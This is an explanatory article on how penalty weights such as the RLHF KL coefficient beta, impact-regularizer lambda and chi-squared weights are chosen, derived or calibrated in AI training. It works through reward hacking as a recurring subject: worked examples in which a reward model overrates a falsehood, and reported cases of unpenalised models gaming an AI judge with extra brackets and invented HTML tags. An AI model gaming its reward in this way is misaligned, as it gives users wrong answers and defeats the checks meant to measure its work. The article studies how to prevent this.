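# Free parameters in AI safety heuristics: fitted settings and signs of a missing mechanism

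## What is a free parameter in a safety heuristic?

A free parameter is a number that a model or rule uses but does not determine, so someone has to set it. A heuristic is a simplified rule or model that guides a decision without a proof that it is right in every case, and heuristics in AI safety have many free parameters. Engineers who train a chatbot choose how many points to subtract when its behaviour drifts too far from where it started. Researchers who design a household robot choose how much to lower its score for disturbing the house. Forecasters assume a growth rate for AI progress and use it to calculate a date. Each rule may be sensible and still give a bad answer, because the number is wrong or because tuning it has hidden a gap in the rule.

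### Benefit minus weighted penalty

Many of these heuristics share one form:

score = benefit − λ × penalty

Suppose a courier firm ranks its drivers by benefit minus λ (lambda) times penalty, where the benefit is the number of parcels a driver delivers intact in a shift and the penalty is the number the driver breaks. The penalty weight λ is then the number of intact deliveries that one breakage cancels. If driver A delivers 100 and breaks 4, while driver B delivers 90 and breaks 1, A scores higher when λ is 2 (92 to 88), but B scores higher when λ is 5 (85 to 80). The ranking flips at λ = 3⅓, and the formula doesn't determine whether the firm should set λ above or below that value.

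An early version for AI comes from Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted a way to give a very powerful system a modest goal, such as filtering spam from one email account, without the system shutting down the internet to achieve it. Their formula is U = u − μR, where u measures success at the goal, R measures how much the system changes the world, and μ is "some scaling factor". They capped u but not R, so that no amount of success could offset an arbitrarily large impact.

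*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses the same form and defines the penalty as a distance between the state the system has brought about and a baseline state, such as the one that would have followed if the system had done nothing. The designer therefore chooses the baseline, the measure of distance and λ. All three are settings, although only λ looks like a free parameter. *The Parameter Was Inside You All Along*, a post on the physicist's blog 4gravitons, makes the general point that a theorist who tried several models and kept one has done some fitting that the parameter count leaves out, and that deciding what to count takes judgement.

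A penalty weight in a heuristic resembles a coupling constant in physics, which sets how strongly two things interact. The electric charge, for example, sets how strongly electrons respond to the electromagnetic force. As a pure number, the strength of that force is about 1/137, a value physicists measure because the theory does not supply it. The penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against the benefit. At λ = 0, the penalty has no effect and the system pursues the benefit regardless.

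The comparison has limits. Every laboratory that measures the electromagnetic coupling at a given energy gets the same answer. The value changes with energy, to about 1/127 in high-energy collisions, but the theory predicts this change. Heuristics rarely come with a theory that predicts how their parameters vary. The value 1/137 is also the same in any system of units, unlike the value of λ.

### Why a bare λ means nothing

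Suppose the courier firm starts counting deliveries in euros, at €10 each. The roads, the vans and the parcels stay as they were.

| Benefit counted in | λ | Driver A | Driver B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parcels | 2 | 92 | 88 | A |
| parcels | 5 | 80 | 85 | B |
| euros | 5 | 980 | 895 | A |
| euros | 50 | 800 | 850 | B |

A manager who keeps λ at 5 in the new units unintentionally reverses the ranking. To keep the old policy, the manager must also multiply λ by 10. "λ = 5" is therefore incomplete without its units. With units, the same rule can be stated as either "five deliveries per breakage" or "€50 per breakage".

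In general, multiplying both the benefit and λ by a positive number c multiplies every score by c, so the top-scoring option stays the same. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) states this result for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The system learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the paper's model, λ multiplies a bonus for acting randomly instead of a penalty, but replacing the reward f and the weight λ with cf and cλ still leaves the best policy unchanged.

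This matters to Zhu and colleagues because they want to infer, from the tracks of migrating storks, the reward and the λ that would explain each track. Tracks alone cannot distinguish the pair (f, λ) from (10f, 10λ), no matter how many birds are tracked. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that many values of the parameter fit the data equally well. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the overall size of the reward in advance, which leaves a single value of λ to estimate.

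The same fact causes trouble in training. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) notes that the ratio of the weight to the reward scale determines how much a system explores. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used training algorithm, tested different reward scales. With small rewards the policy stayed close to random and learned little, with large ones it learned quickly at first, and the best scale varied by environment. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), the smallest penalty that kept a simulated agent safe also depended on several settings: the weight given to randomness, the reward function and how steeply the agent discounted later rewards. Copying a λ from another paper is therefore risky unless everything it was tuned against is copied too.

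### Four things the number can be

Part of a typical λ is a conversion of units, like the €10 per parcel. As Lindner and colleagues point out, λ generally has to make the penalty comparable with the reward, although some side-effect penalties are already in units of reward. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, with a penalty where the preference data look unreliable. This penalty needs converting because it comes from an outside source on its own scale, so a multiplier brings it to a chosen percentage of the average reward. That percentage is now the free parameter, which is an improvement on a raw multiplier because 30% means much the same thing in any units.

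The €50 may also be a value judgement about how much the firm minds a broken parcel, so two managers who agree on every fact about the business could still set it differently. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the same problem in designing a reward for a self-driving car, where someone has to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort and compliance with traffic law. Data, such as how often hard braking injures someone, can inform that choice but cannot settle it.

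The number may also be an empirical quantity that nobody has measured yet. If a broken parcel costs the firm a certain amount on average in refunds and lost customers, then λ has a correct value, which the firm could find in its accounts. In *Parameter Formulation and Estimation in System Dynamics Model*, Graham (1976) holds simulations of things like a city's housing stock to the standard that each parameter in a properly formulated model corresponds to some real process. One common reading of λ in side-effect penalties also fits this description, at least in part. Lindner and colleagues quote an earlier paper that treats λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how far the specified reward might be wrong. That belief can be more or less accurate, because the actual error in the reward doesn't depend on what the designer believes.

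Finding such a number is called calibration. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (Wilkinson and Lanyon, 2023) defines it as estimating a simulator's unknown parameters from observational data. In safety work, the word also covers setting a weight so that the system meets a stated target, such as at most one breakage per shift. Calibration can lead to overfitting, where the model matches the noise in the data as well as the signal and then predicts new data badly. A firm that chooses λ = 3.71 because that value best reproduces last month's bonuses has probably overfitted. The usual check is to fit on one part of the data and predict the rest, though a heuristic may need further tests.

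The fourth possibility is the most troublesome. Suppose most of the breakages happen in one van with worn suspension. The firm could raise λ until breakages fell to an acceptable level, and the rule would look well tuned. But the formula has no term for the van's suspension, so the tuned λ is compensating for it. The worn suspension is an unmodelled mechanism, a process that affects the outcome but is missing from the model. If the firm repairs the suspension or buys a second bad van, the tuned value will be wrong.

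*Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) demonstrates this in a case where the right answer is known. It generated artificial data from a model of blood flow, then fitted a simpler model that lacked one of the resistances. The larger the missing resistance, the further the fitted value of the remaining one was from its true value. Adding a term for the gap between model and reality made the estimates reasonable again, with realistic uncertainty.

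Error bars don't reveal this problem. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) explains that a fit that ignores the gap between model and reality finds a "pseudo-true" value, the best one for the wrong model. The error bars measure uncertainty about that value only, so they can be narrow even when the value is wrong. Adding a correction term doesn't reliably fix this. Wilkinson and Lanyon warn that if the correction is flexible enough, some version of it will make any parameter value fit the data, and the identifiability problem returns.

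A single λ can be all four at once, which is part of why people keep repeating the same arguments about it. The usual machine learning term, hyperparameter, means a setting that someone chooses before training, usually by trying several values, and that the main procedure does not learn. The term describes how people choose the number but doesn't settle what the number is. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it for the weight on random exploration, advises tuning that weight for each environment, and notes that this tuning introduces a new hyperparameter, a target level of randomness.

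### Training penalties, side-effect penalties and forecasts

Discussing training penalties requires distinguishing the true reward from the proxy reward. The true reward is what designers want, which they usually cannot write down in a form a computer can score. They train instead on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in. Laidlaw and colleagues use a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and a natural proxy is average vehicle speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy seems reasonable. However, an optimiser may find unusual ways of driving that raise the average speed but lengthen the commute.

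Two definitions of reward hacking are worth distinguishing. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Suppose a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but is worth half as much to the owner. The condition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the full range of randomised policies, a proxy and a true reward are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. But as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes, hackability leaves open whether the policy that training produces does well or badly. Laidlaw and colleagues use a base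 policy, the behaviour the system starts from, as a threshold. They count it as hacking when the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved.

Given this threshold, one remedy is to keep the system near its base policy, where the proxy still tracks the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective for language models trained on human preferences as the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The KL coefficient β is this family's version of λ.

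KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler, in full) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each outcome, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, multiply by the new probability, and add up the results. Suppose a starting model answers a certain question "A" half the time and "B" half the time, and the trained model answers "A" 90% of the time. Then

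KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

An unchanged model would score zero. The measure is not symmetric, so going from 90/10 back to 50/50 gives a different value, 0.511. It becomes infinite if the trained model assigns any probability to an answer the starting model never gives, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the penalty rules out such answers.

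Now suppose the proxy reward is 1 for "A" and 0 for "B". The policy that maximises reward minus β × KL answers "A" 52.5% of the time at β = 10, 73.1% at β = 1, and 99.995% at β = 0.1. If the reward for "A" is raised to 10, β = 10 gives 73.1%, consistent with the rescaling argument. Whether the shift towards "A" is bad depends on the true reward. In one experiment in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), some multiple-choice questions came with a hint. On those questions, the proxy rewarded the hinted answer, while the true reward was given only for the correct one. If "A" is a hinted wrong answer, every value of β in the example leaves the model less accurate than the 50% it started with, and β affects only the size of the drop.

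Side-effect penalties use the same arithmetic, but the penalty measures disturbance to the surroundings instead of distance from a starting policy. The formulas of Armstrong and Levinstein and of Lindner and colleagues are examples. If λ is too small, the robot breaks things on its way to the goal, and if λ is too large, it gets little done.

Forecasts have free parameters too, although they have no penalty term. If a forecaster assumes that some measure of AI ability doubles every six months, a roughly thousandfold increase (ten doublings) takes five years. With a doubling time of four months, it takes three years and four months. The doubling time is a free parameter because the exponential form does not determine it, and a short, noisy record may fit either value.

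## How is the penalty weight chosen when a model is trained on a learned reward?

Every team that trains a language model on human preferences has to choose β, the weight on the KL penalty, or leave the penalty out. A short derivation gives the policy that each β should produce, but it doesn't determine which β to use. Teams mostly choose it by trying a few values or copying someone else's, and many recent papers set it to zero.

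### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, followed the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which works roughly like this:

1. Engineers take a model pretrained on a large amount of text and train it further on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. The result is the starting model, or base policy.
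2. The model writes answers to many prompts, and people compare them in pairs and mark the one they prefer.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving every answer a score. This score is the proxy reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for converting reward scores into preference probabilities, in which an answer that scores d points more than another is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). A one-point lead means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a three-point lead means 95%. Only differences between scores count, so the zero point is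 arbitrary.

The reward model was trained on answers that earlier models wrote. As the policy changes, it produces kinds of answers that were rare in that training data, and the reward model's scores for them are less reliable. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which training amplifies the reward model's errors. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that the policy can end up writing nonsense that scores well. The KL penalty is meant to slow the policy's drift.

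There are too many possible answers to compute the divergence exactly, so the training program estimates it by averaging the logarithm of the new-to-old probability ratio over sampled answers. A few rare answers can have very large ratios, so engineers often cap the logarithm at a threshold. Tang and colleagues show that the cap reduces noise but biases the penalty, so the threshold is another setting to choose.

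### The best policy for a given β

For one prompt, let p(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, r(y) the proxy reward and q(y) the probability under a new policy. Training tries to maximise

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)]

Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(q) = β Σ q(y) ln[p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / q(y)]

The quantities p(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a proper probability distribution, p_β(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

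J(q) = β ln Z − β × KL(q from p_β)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is p_β, which is each answer's starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then renormalised.

The percentages in the previous section's two-answer example came from this formula.

Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and adds that a real network can't represent every distribution. At best, training can reach the distribution closest to p_β in KL divergence among those the network can represent.

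Because of the exponential, halving β also squares every multiplying factor. As β falls, an answer that is rare but scores very highly can therefore stay rare over a wide range of values and then make up most of the output.

### Three answers and one error in the reward model

Suppose a model gives a dull answer to some prompt with probability 0.700, a good one with probability 0.299 and a plausible falsehood with probability 0.001. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 5, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −5.

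At β = 2, the multiplying factors are 1, e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 and e^2.5 ≈ 12.2. The products are 0.700, 0.493 and 0.012, which sum to 1.205. Dividing each product by that sum gives the third row of the table.

| β | Dull | Good | False | KL | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 64.4% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.008 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
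| 2 | 58.1% | 40.9% | 1.0% | 0.043 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 48.9% | 8.9% | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 8.9% | 88.3% | 5.8 | 4.51 | −4.33 |

The best β is very close to 2, and the trained model is worse than the untrained one when β is below about 1.3. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives the same kind of trade-off for any finite list of answers.

An engineer running this training sees the KL and the proxy reward but not the last column. Both rise steadily as β falls, and nothing special happens to them at β = 2. If the third answer were excellent, with a true reward of 5, the reward model would be right about everything and the best β would be as small as possible, but the engineer would see the same numbers. Finding the best β therefore takes independent information about the true reward, such as people's ratings of the trained model's answers. Even that can fail, since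 a reviewer who reads 50 answers at β = 2 has a 60% chance of seeing no falsehoods.

### Sweeps, defaults, controllers and schedules

The most direct way to choose β is to run a sweep, training one model for each of several values and keeping the best. Ackermann and colleagues tried six values between 0.03 and 0.08 for a small summarisation model and four between 0.04 and 0.10 for a larger one. They could judge the results properly because their experiment used a stronger reward model as the "true" reward.

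Most sweeps choose the weight by benchmark score instead, which can overfit it to that benchmark. In *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026), which trains a model to identify security weaknesses in Python code, halving β from 0.04 to 0.02 lowered the error score by about 5%, from 614.1 to 584.3. But some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers had no separate validation data and chose their settings by the score on the test benchmark, as they acknowledge.

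Copying a default takes less work. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same 0.04 as its baseline setting, but its penalty measures distance from the policy that wrote the latest batch of answers, because its experiments train from scratch and have no starting model to stay near. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001.

The effect of a given β also depends on whether the KL penalty is summed or averaged over a response. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) compared the two. At β = 0.25, the averaged penalty had almost no effect, while the summed penalty made training unstable, partly because long responses incurred much larger penalties than short ones. It took a β of 50 for the averaged penalty to suppress learning.

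A controller adjusts β during training to hold the KL near a target, raising β when the measured KL is above the target and lowering it when the KL is below. With a target of 0.043, a controller in the three-answer example would settle at β = 2. The advantage over a fixed β is that rescaling the rewards doesn't change the KL that a given target allows. However, someone still has to pick the target, and a target of 0.43 would eliminate nearly all the true reward.

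β can also change on a schedule during training. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, trained models to write database queries with β at 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. On their smaller model, this schedule scored 2.09 percentage points higher than keeping β at zero throughout. The model's answers also stayed varied for about twice as long, which gave it more variation to learn from. They compared only these two settings, so the result supports having some penalty early on but doesn't show that the decay helped, since a constant 0.001 might have done as well.

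Another kind of schedule keeps β fixed and changes the reference model. After a certain number of steps, the trainer replaces the starting model in the penalty with the current model. In theory, i rounds of this at a given β lead to the same optimum as a single round at β/i. In the three-answer example, two full rounds at β = 2 would end at the β = 1 row, with the true reward down from 0.36 to 0.04. Yet when Ackermann and colleagues tested such resets on a summarisation task, the resets beat every fixed β in the sweep for the small model, winning 78.1% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.2% with a fixed β. They suggest that long training between resets steers the model towards solutions where small changes don't alter the reward much and the reward model is more accurate. If so, the result depends on the path training takes as well as the optimum, and the formula for p_β covers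 only the optimum.

### Why many recent papers set β to zero

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's output, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but many teams now drop it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) both omit the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models among those who removed it, and the Kimi team among those who kept it for stability.

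Tests on tasks with checkable answers mostly support dropping the penalty. In *iGRPO* (2026), a maths-training study, average scores were 69.87% with a penalty weight (β) of 0, 70.23% at 0.0001, 69.31% at 0.001 and 69.91% at 0.01. These differences follow no pattern, and the study chose zero because it was simpler. *AGPO* (2026) found that accuracy on one maths benchmark fell slightly as β rose, from 77.2% at 0 to 76.8% at 0.0005 and 76.3% at 0.001, although performance at zero declined after hundreds of training steps. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found that removing the penalty made a negligible difference to the final score, but kept the penalty in its final run.

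Some arithmetic suggests why such small values have so little effect. If the starting model solves a problem by one method 1% of the time, and training makes it always use that method, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.0046, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

In theory, even a tiny β has a different effect from a β of zero. Dymetman shows that with a right-or-wrong reward, as β shrinks, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its mix of correct answers unchanged. At exactly zero, every policy that is always correct is equally optimal, including one that gives the same answer every time. But a real network usually can't achieve the ideal mix, and Dymetman argues that lowering β then pushes the network towards a few correct answers. That would help to explain why training often raises a model's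 accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts.

None of this makes β = 0 safe when the reward is learned. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small models on school maths problems, once with an exact check of the answer and once with another language model as judge. The percentages are correct answers on test problems:

| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Untrained | No penalty | KL penalty |
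|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| exact check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty was useless or harmful when the reward came from an exact check, but when it came from a judge, the larger model collapsed without the penalty, falling from 37.5% to 1.9%. The researchers saw unpenalised models get undeserved reward from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The results for the larger model come from single runs, but a fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

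Setting the penalty weight β to zero can also fail when the reward is checkable. *Target Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO collapsed at β = 0 when the reward came only at the end of a task, though the penalty was again towards the recent policy. In *Where to Look* (2026), training a model to move through a scene to a target viewpoint lowered its success rate from 24.8% to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and to 9.4% at β = 0.01, the only two values tried.

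Too large a β can also harm training. Huang and colleagues trained a maths model until just before its validation score began to fall, then continued with a penalty for moving away from that point. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A value of 1 prevented it but also stopped any further progress. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), a β of 0.5 could make training collapse. But for the video generator in *KVPO* (2026), values of 3 to 5 worked best. Its main visual quality score was 8.86 before training, 6.92 at β = 0, 10.22 at β = 3 and 9.68 at β = 20. Values from 1 to 10 all scored above 10, so the exact choice hardly mattered in that range. The best values in these papers range from zero to 5, which is not so surprising because the meaning of β depends heavily on the scale of the reward and how the KL is added up.

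### Is the penalty just early stopping?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did little more than early stopping, which means ending a training run before the model gets worse. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, so they could measure both the proxy reward and the true one. They fitted curves to the rise and fall of the true reward, and also trained with several values of the penalty weight, β. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL. A larger β made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, as stopping the run would have.

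They added that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", most of which they had left at default settings. Their training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), limits how far the policy moves at each update, which acts as a hidden KL penalty even when β = 0.

In an idealised case, stopping training early can produce exactly the same model as a KL penalty. Suppose a trainer uses no penalty, and at each step it multiplies every answer's probability by exp(0.01 × reward) and renormalises. After 50 steps, it has multiplied the starting probabilities by exp(0.5 × reward), which gives the optimum for a penalty weight of β = 2. It reaches the optimum for β = 1 after 100 steps and for β = 0.5 after 200. Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the engineers used β = 2 and trained to convergence, or used no penalty and stopped at step 50.

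This is the identifiability problem again, because the results cannot separate the effect of β from that of the length of training. If two settings produce the same curve of true reward against KL, a good final score is not evidence for one over the other. A reported success with β = 0.02 is a result for that value combined with a particular number of steps and learning rate. It doesn't show that the penalty was necessary, or that 0.02 would suit a run twice as long.

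Real training doesn't exactly match the idealised version, even in the 2022 experiments. At a given KL, the penalised models earned more proxy reward than the unpenalised ones, with no measurable gain in true reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the penalised and unpenalised models must therefore have learned different policies. Two models can have the same true reward and the same KL on the test prompts and still behave differently elsewhere.

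Later work partly contradicts the finding. Ackermann and colleagues trained models of three sizes to follow instructions, using early stopping in every run and tuning β for each size. Adding the KL penalty still raised the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers, from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, it should have made no difference. The results may disagree because Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers, so their training lacked PPO's implicit restraint on changes to the model and the explicit penalty mattered more. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. The group's proposed alternative, which penalises steep gradients instead of KL, did better still at all three sizes.

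There is also evidence that KL is not the only thing that matters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several sizes with a method that restricts the policy to the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on. The penalised policies started to lose true reward while still fairly close to the starting model, whereas the other method let the policy move further away without that loss. In the three-answer example, no β gives a true reward above 0.36 while the falsehood is available, but ruling it out would let the true reward approach 1 as β fell towards zero.

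## Can the weight be derived or calibrated instead of picked?

A team has three main alternatives to picking a penalty weight by trial or habit. It can calculate the weight from the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward, let a controller adjust it until the system meets a target, or fit it once to a sample of answers with known true rewards. These methods come with theorems, but each theorem needs an input that somebody has to measure or choose.

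### Deriving the weight from a correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a formula for the weight from how closely the proxy follows the true reward under the base policy. Instead of the usual KL penalty, they use the chi-squared divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and the base policy's.

An occupancy measure gives the share of time that a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. It can change a lot even when the policy's choices barely change. Suppose a cleaning robot has a 0.1% chance each minute of rolling down a step that it can't climb back up. Over 1,000 minutes, it spends an average of 37% of its time at the bottom. If training raises the chance to 0.2%, the robot behaves almost the same in any given minute, but it spends an average of 57% of its time stuck. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalising changes in a policy's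 choices can't, in general, guarantee that the true reward won't fall. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, comparing choices is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures.

To calculate the chi-squared divergence (χ²), square each outcome's new probability and divide by its old one, then add up the results and subtract 1. A move from 50/50 to 90/10 gives

χ² = 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 − 1 = 0.64

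compared with a KL divergence of 0.368. The gap is much wider when something rare becomes common. If an answer's probability goes from 1% to 100%, the KL divergence is 4.6 and χ² is 99.

Now let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over everything the base policy does, and let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy reward there. (In this section, r is always a correlation.) For any policy that does nothing the base policy would never do,

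true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

where each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward. Multiplying the bracket by σ turns it into the improvement in average proxy reward minus λ√χ², with

λ = σ√(1 − r²)

If r = 0.6, λ is 0.8σ. If r = 0.8, λ is 0.6σ. A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty.

The proof splits the proxy reward, in standard deviations, into r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r². A new policy could raise its proxy reward by favoring cases where the remainder is large, without raising the true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this gain to √(1 − r²) × √χ², and the penalty subtracts exactly that maximum.

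The base policy scores zero on the right-hand side, so the policy that maximises the bound can't have a lower true reward than the base policy. That rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, they constructed a small decision problem in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero. If the bound does rise above zero in training, the true reward must be higher than the base policy's.

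The formula does well in the previous section's three-answer example, where the model could give a dull answer, a good one or a falsehood that the reward model overrated. Under the untrained model, r is 0.787 and σ is 0.481, so λ is 0.297. The best policy under the chi-squared penalty with that weight gives the good answer 97.4% of the time and the falsehood 2.6% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.84. With the KL penalty, no coefficient β raised that average above 0.36. The KL penalty lets an answer's probability grow exponentially with its reward, while the chi-squared penalty allows only linear growth. Under the chi-squared penalty, the good answer becomes about 3 times as likely as it was under the untrained model, and the falsehood becomes 26 times as likely but remains rare.

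The derived weight isn't the best one even here, because it guards against the worst case. A weight just below 0.481 would give a true reward of 0.90. Any weight above 0.481 would leave the model unchanged, and a weight of 0.1 would make it state the falsehood every time.

### Where does the correlation come from?

The formula replaces one unknown number with another, since r depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues offer one way to estimate r. If the reward model's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε, so an error of 20% of the variance means r is at least 0.8. But measuring the error requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

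Such a sample can miss the falsehood in the three-answer example. A team that checks 500 of the untrained model's answers has a 61% chance of never seeing it. Because the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly on the other answers, the team would then estimate r = 1, set λ to zero and train a model that gives only the falsehood.

In their own experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues chose λ by search rather than calculating it from a measured r. They tried weights from σ down to 0.01σ, or down to 0.0001σ for a language model, and reported the results for the weight that gave the highest true reward. The formula would give 0.01σ only if r were 0.99995. It helped them choose a range to search, but they selected the weight using the true reward, which a real team wouldn't have.

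Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, made that criticism and proposed a stricter method. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and look for the policy that does best against the worst of them. With the proxy rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the quantity to maximise is

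P − (√(1 − r²) / r) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the new policy's average proxy reward. The weight is now 1.33 for r = 0.6 and 0.75 for r = 0.8, up from 0.8 and 0.6. The penalty itself is smaller, however, because subtracting P² exempts the part of the change that raises the proxy reward as efficiently as possible. Only the rest of the change counts.

In the three-answer example, this method gives the good answer 98.4% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.90. The policy is the same for any assumed r up to about 0.96, so a rough estimate would be enough. But an estimate of exactly 1 would remove the penalty and lead to the falsehood.

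Liu and colleagues write that there is "currently no principled method" for selecting r, the correlation that was supposed to be a property of the proxy, on harder problems. In practice they tuned it as a hyperparameter, training policies with several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case return. This gave r = 0.3 for a traffic simulation and r = 0.9 for a simulated insulin pump.

Nobody can calculate χ² exactly in a large problem, so both groups train a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each situation. The amount of training is another, less visible setting that the theorem doesn't supply. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, and that policies still strayed into situations the base policy never reached. More training reduced the straying in some of the simulations.

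### The weight as the price of a limit

A team may find it easier to say how much harm it will accept than how much benefit one unit of harm should cancel. It can then set a limit on harm and derive the weight from that limit.

Suppose the courier firm from the first section finds that faster driving breaks more parcels, and that drivers who break b parcels per shift can deliver 80 + 20√b. With a limit of 4 breakages, they deliver 120. Raising the limit to 4.1 would add about half a delivery, or about 5 deliveries per extra breakage. This rate is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable benefit rises when the limit is loosened slightly. If the firm drops the limit and instead subtracts 5 points per breakage, drivers who maximise 80 + 20√b − 5b still choose b = 4. The multiplier is 10 for a limit of 1 breakage, and zero for any limit that drivers would stay below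 anyway.

The manager therefore chooses the limit, and the firm's circumstances determine λ. When there are few options, though, there may be no fixed λ that meets the limit exactly. In the first section's example, driver A, who broke 4 parcels, scores higher than driver B, who broke 1, when λ is below 3⅓, and B scores higher when λ is above it. If the firm wants an average of 2 breakages per shift, it can use A for one shift in three and B for the rest. A λ that moves back and forth across 3⅓ would produce this split.

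Constrained training applies this idea to language models. In Safe RLHF, a method from 2024, one model scores each answer for helpfulness and another scores it for harm. The aim is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit. A controller like the one for β in the previous section adjusts the multiplier λ during training to keep the harm score within that limit.

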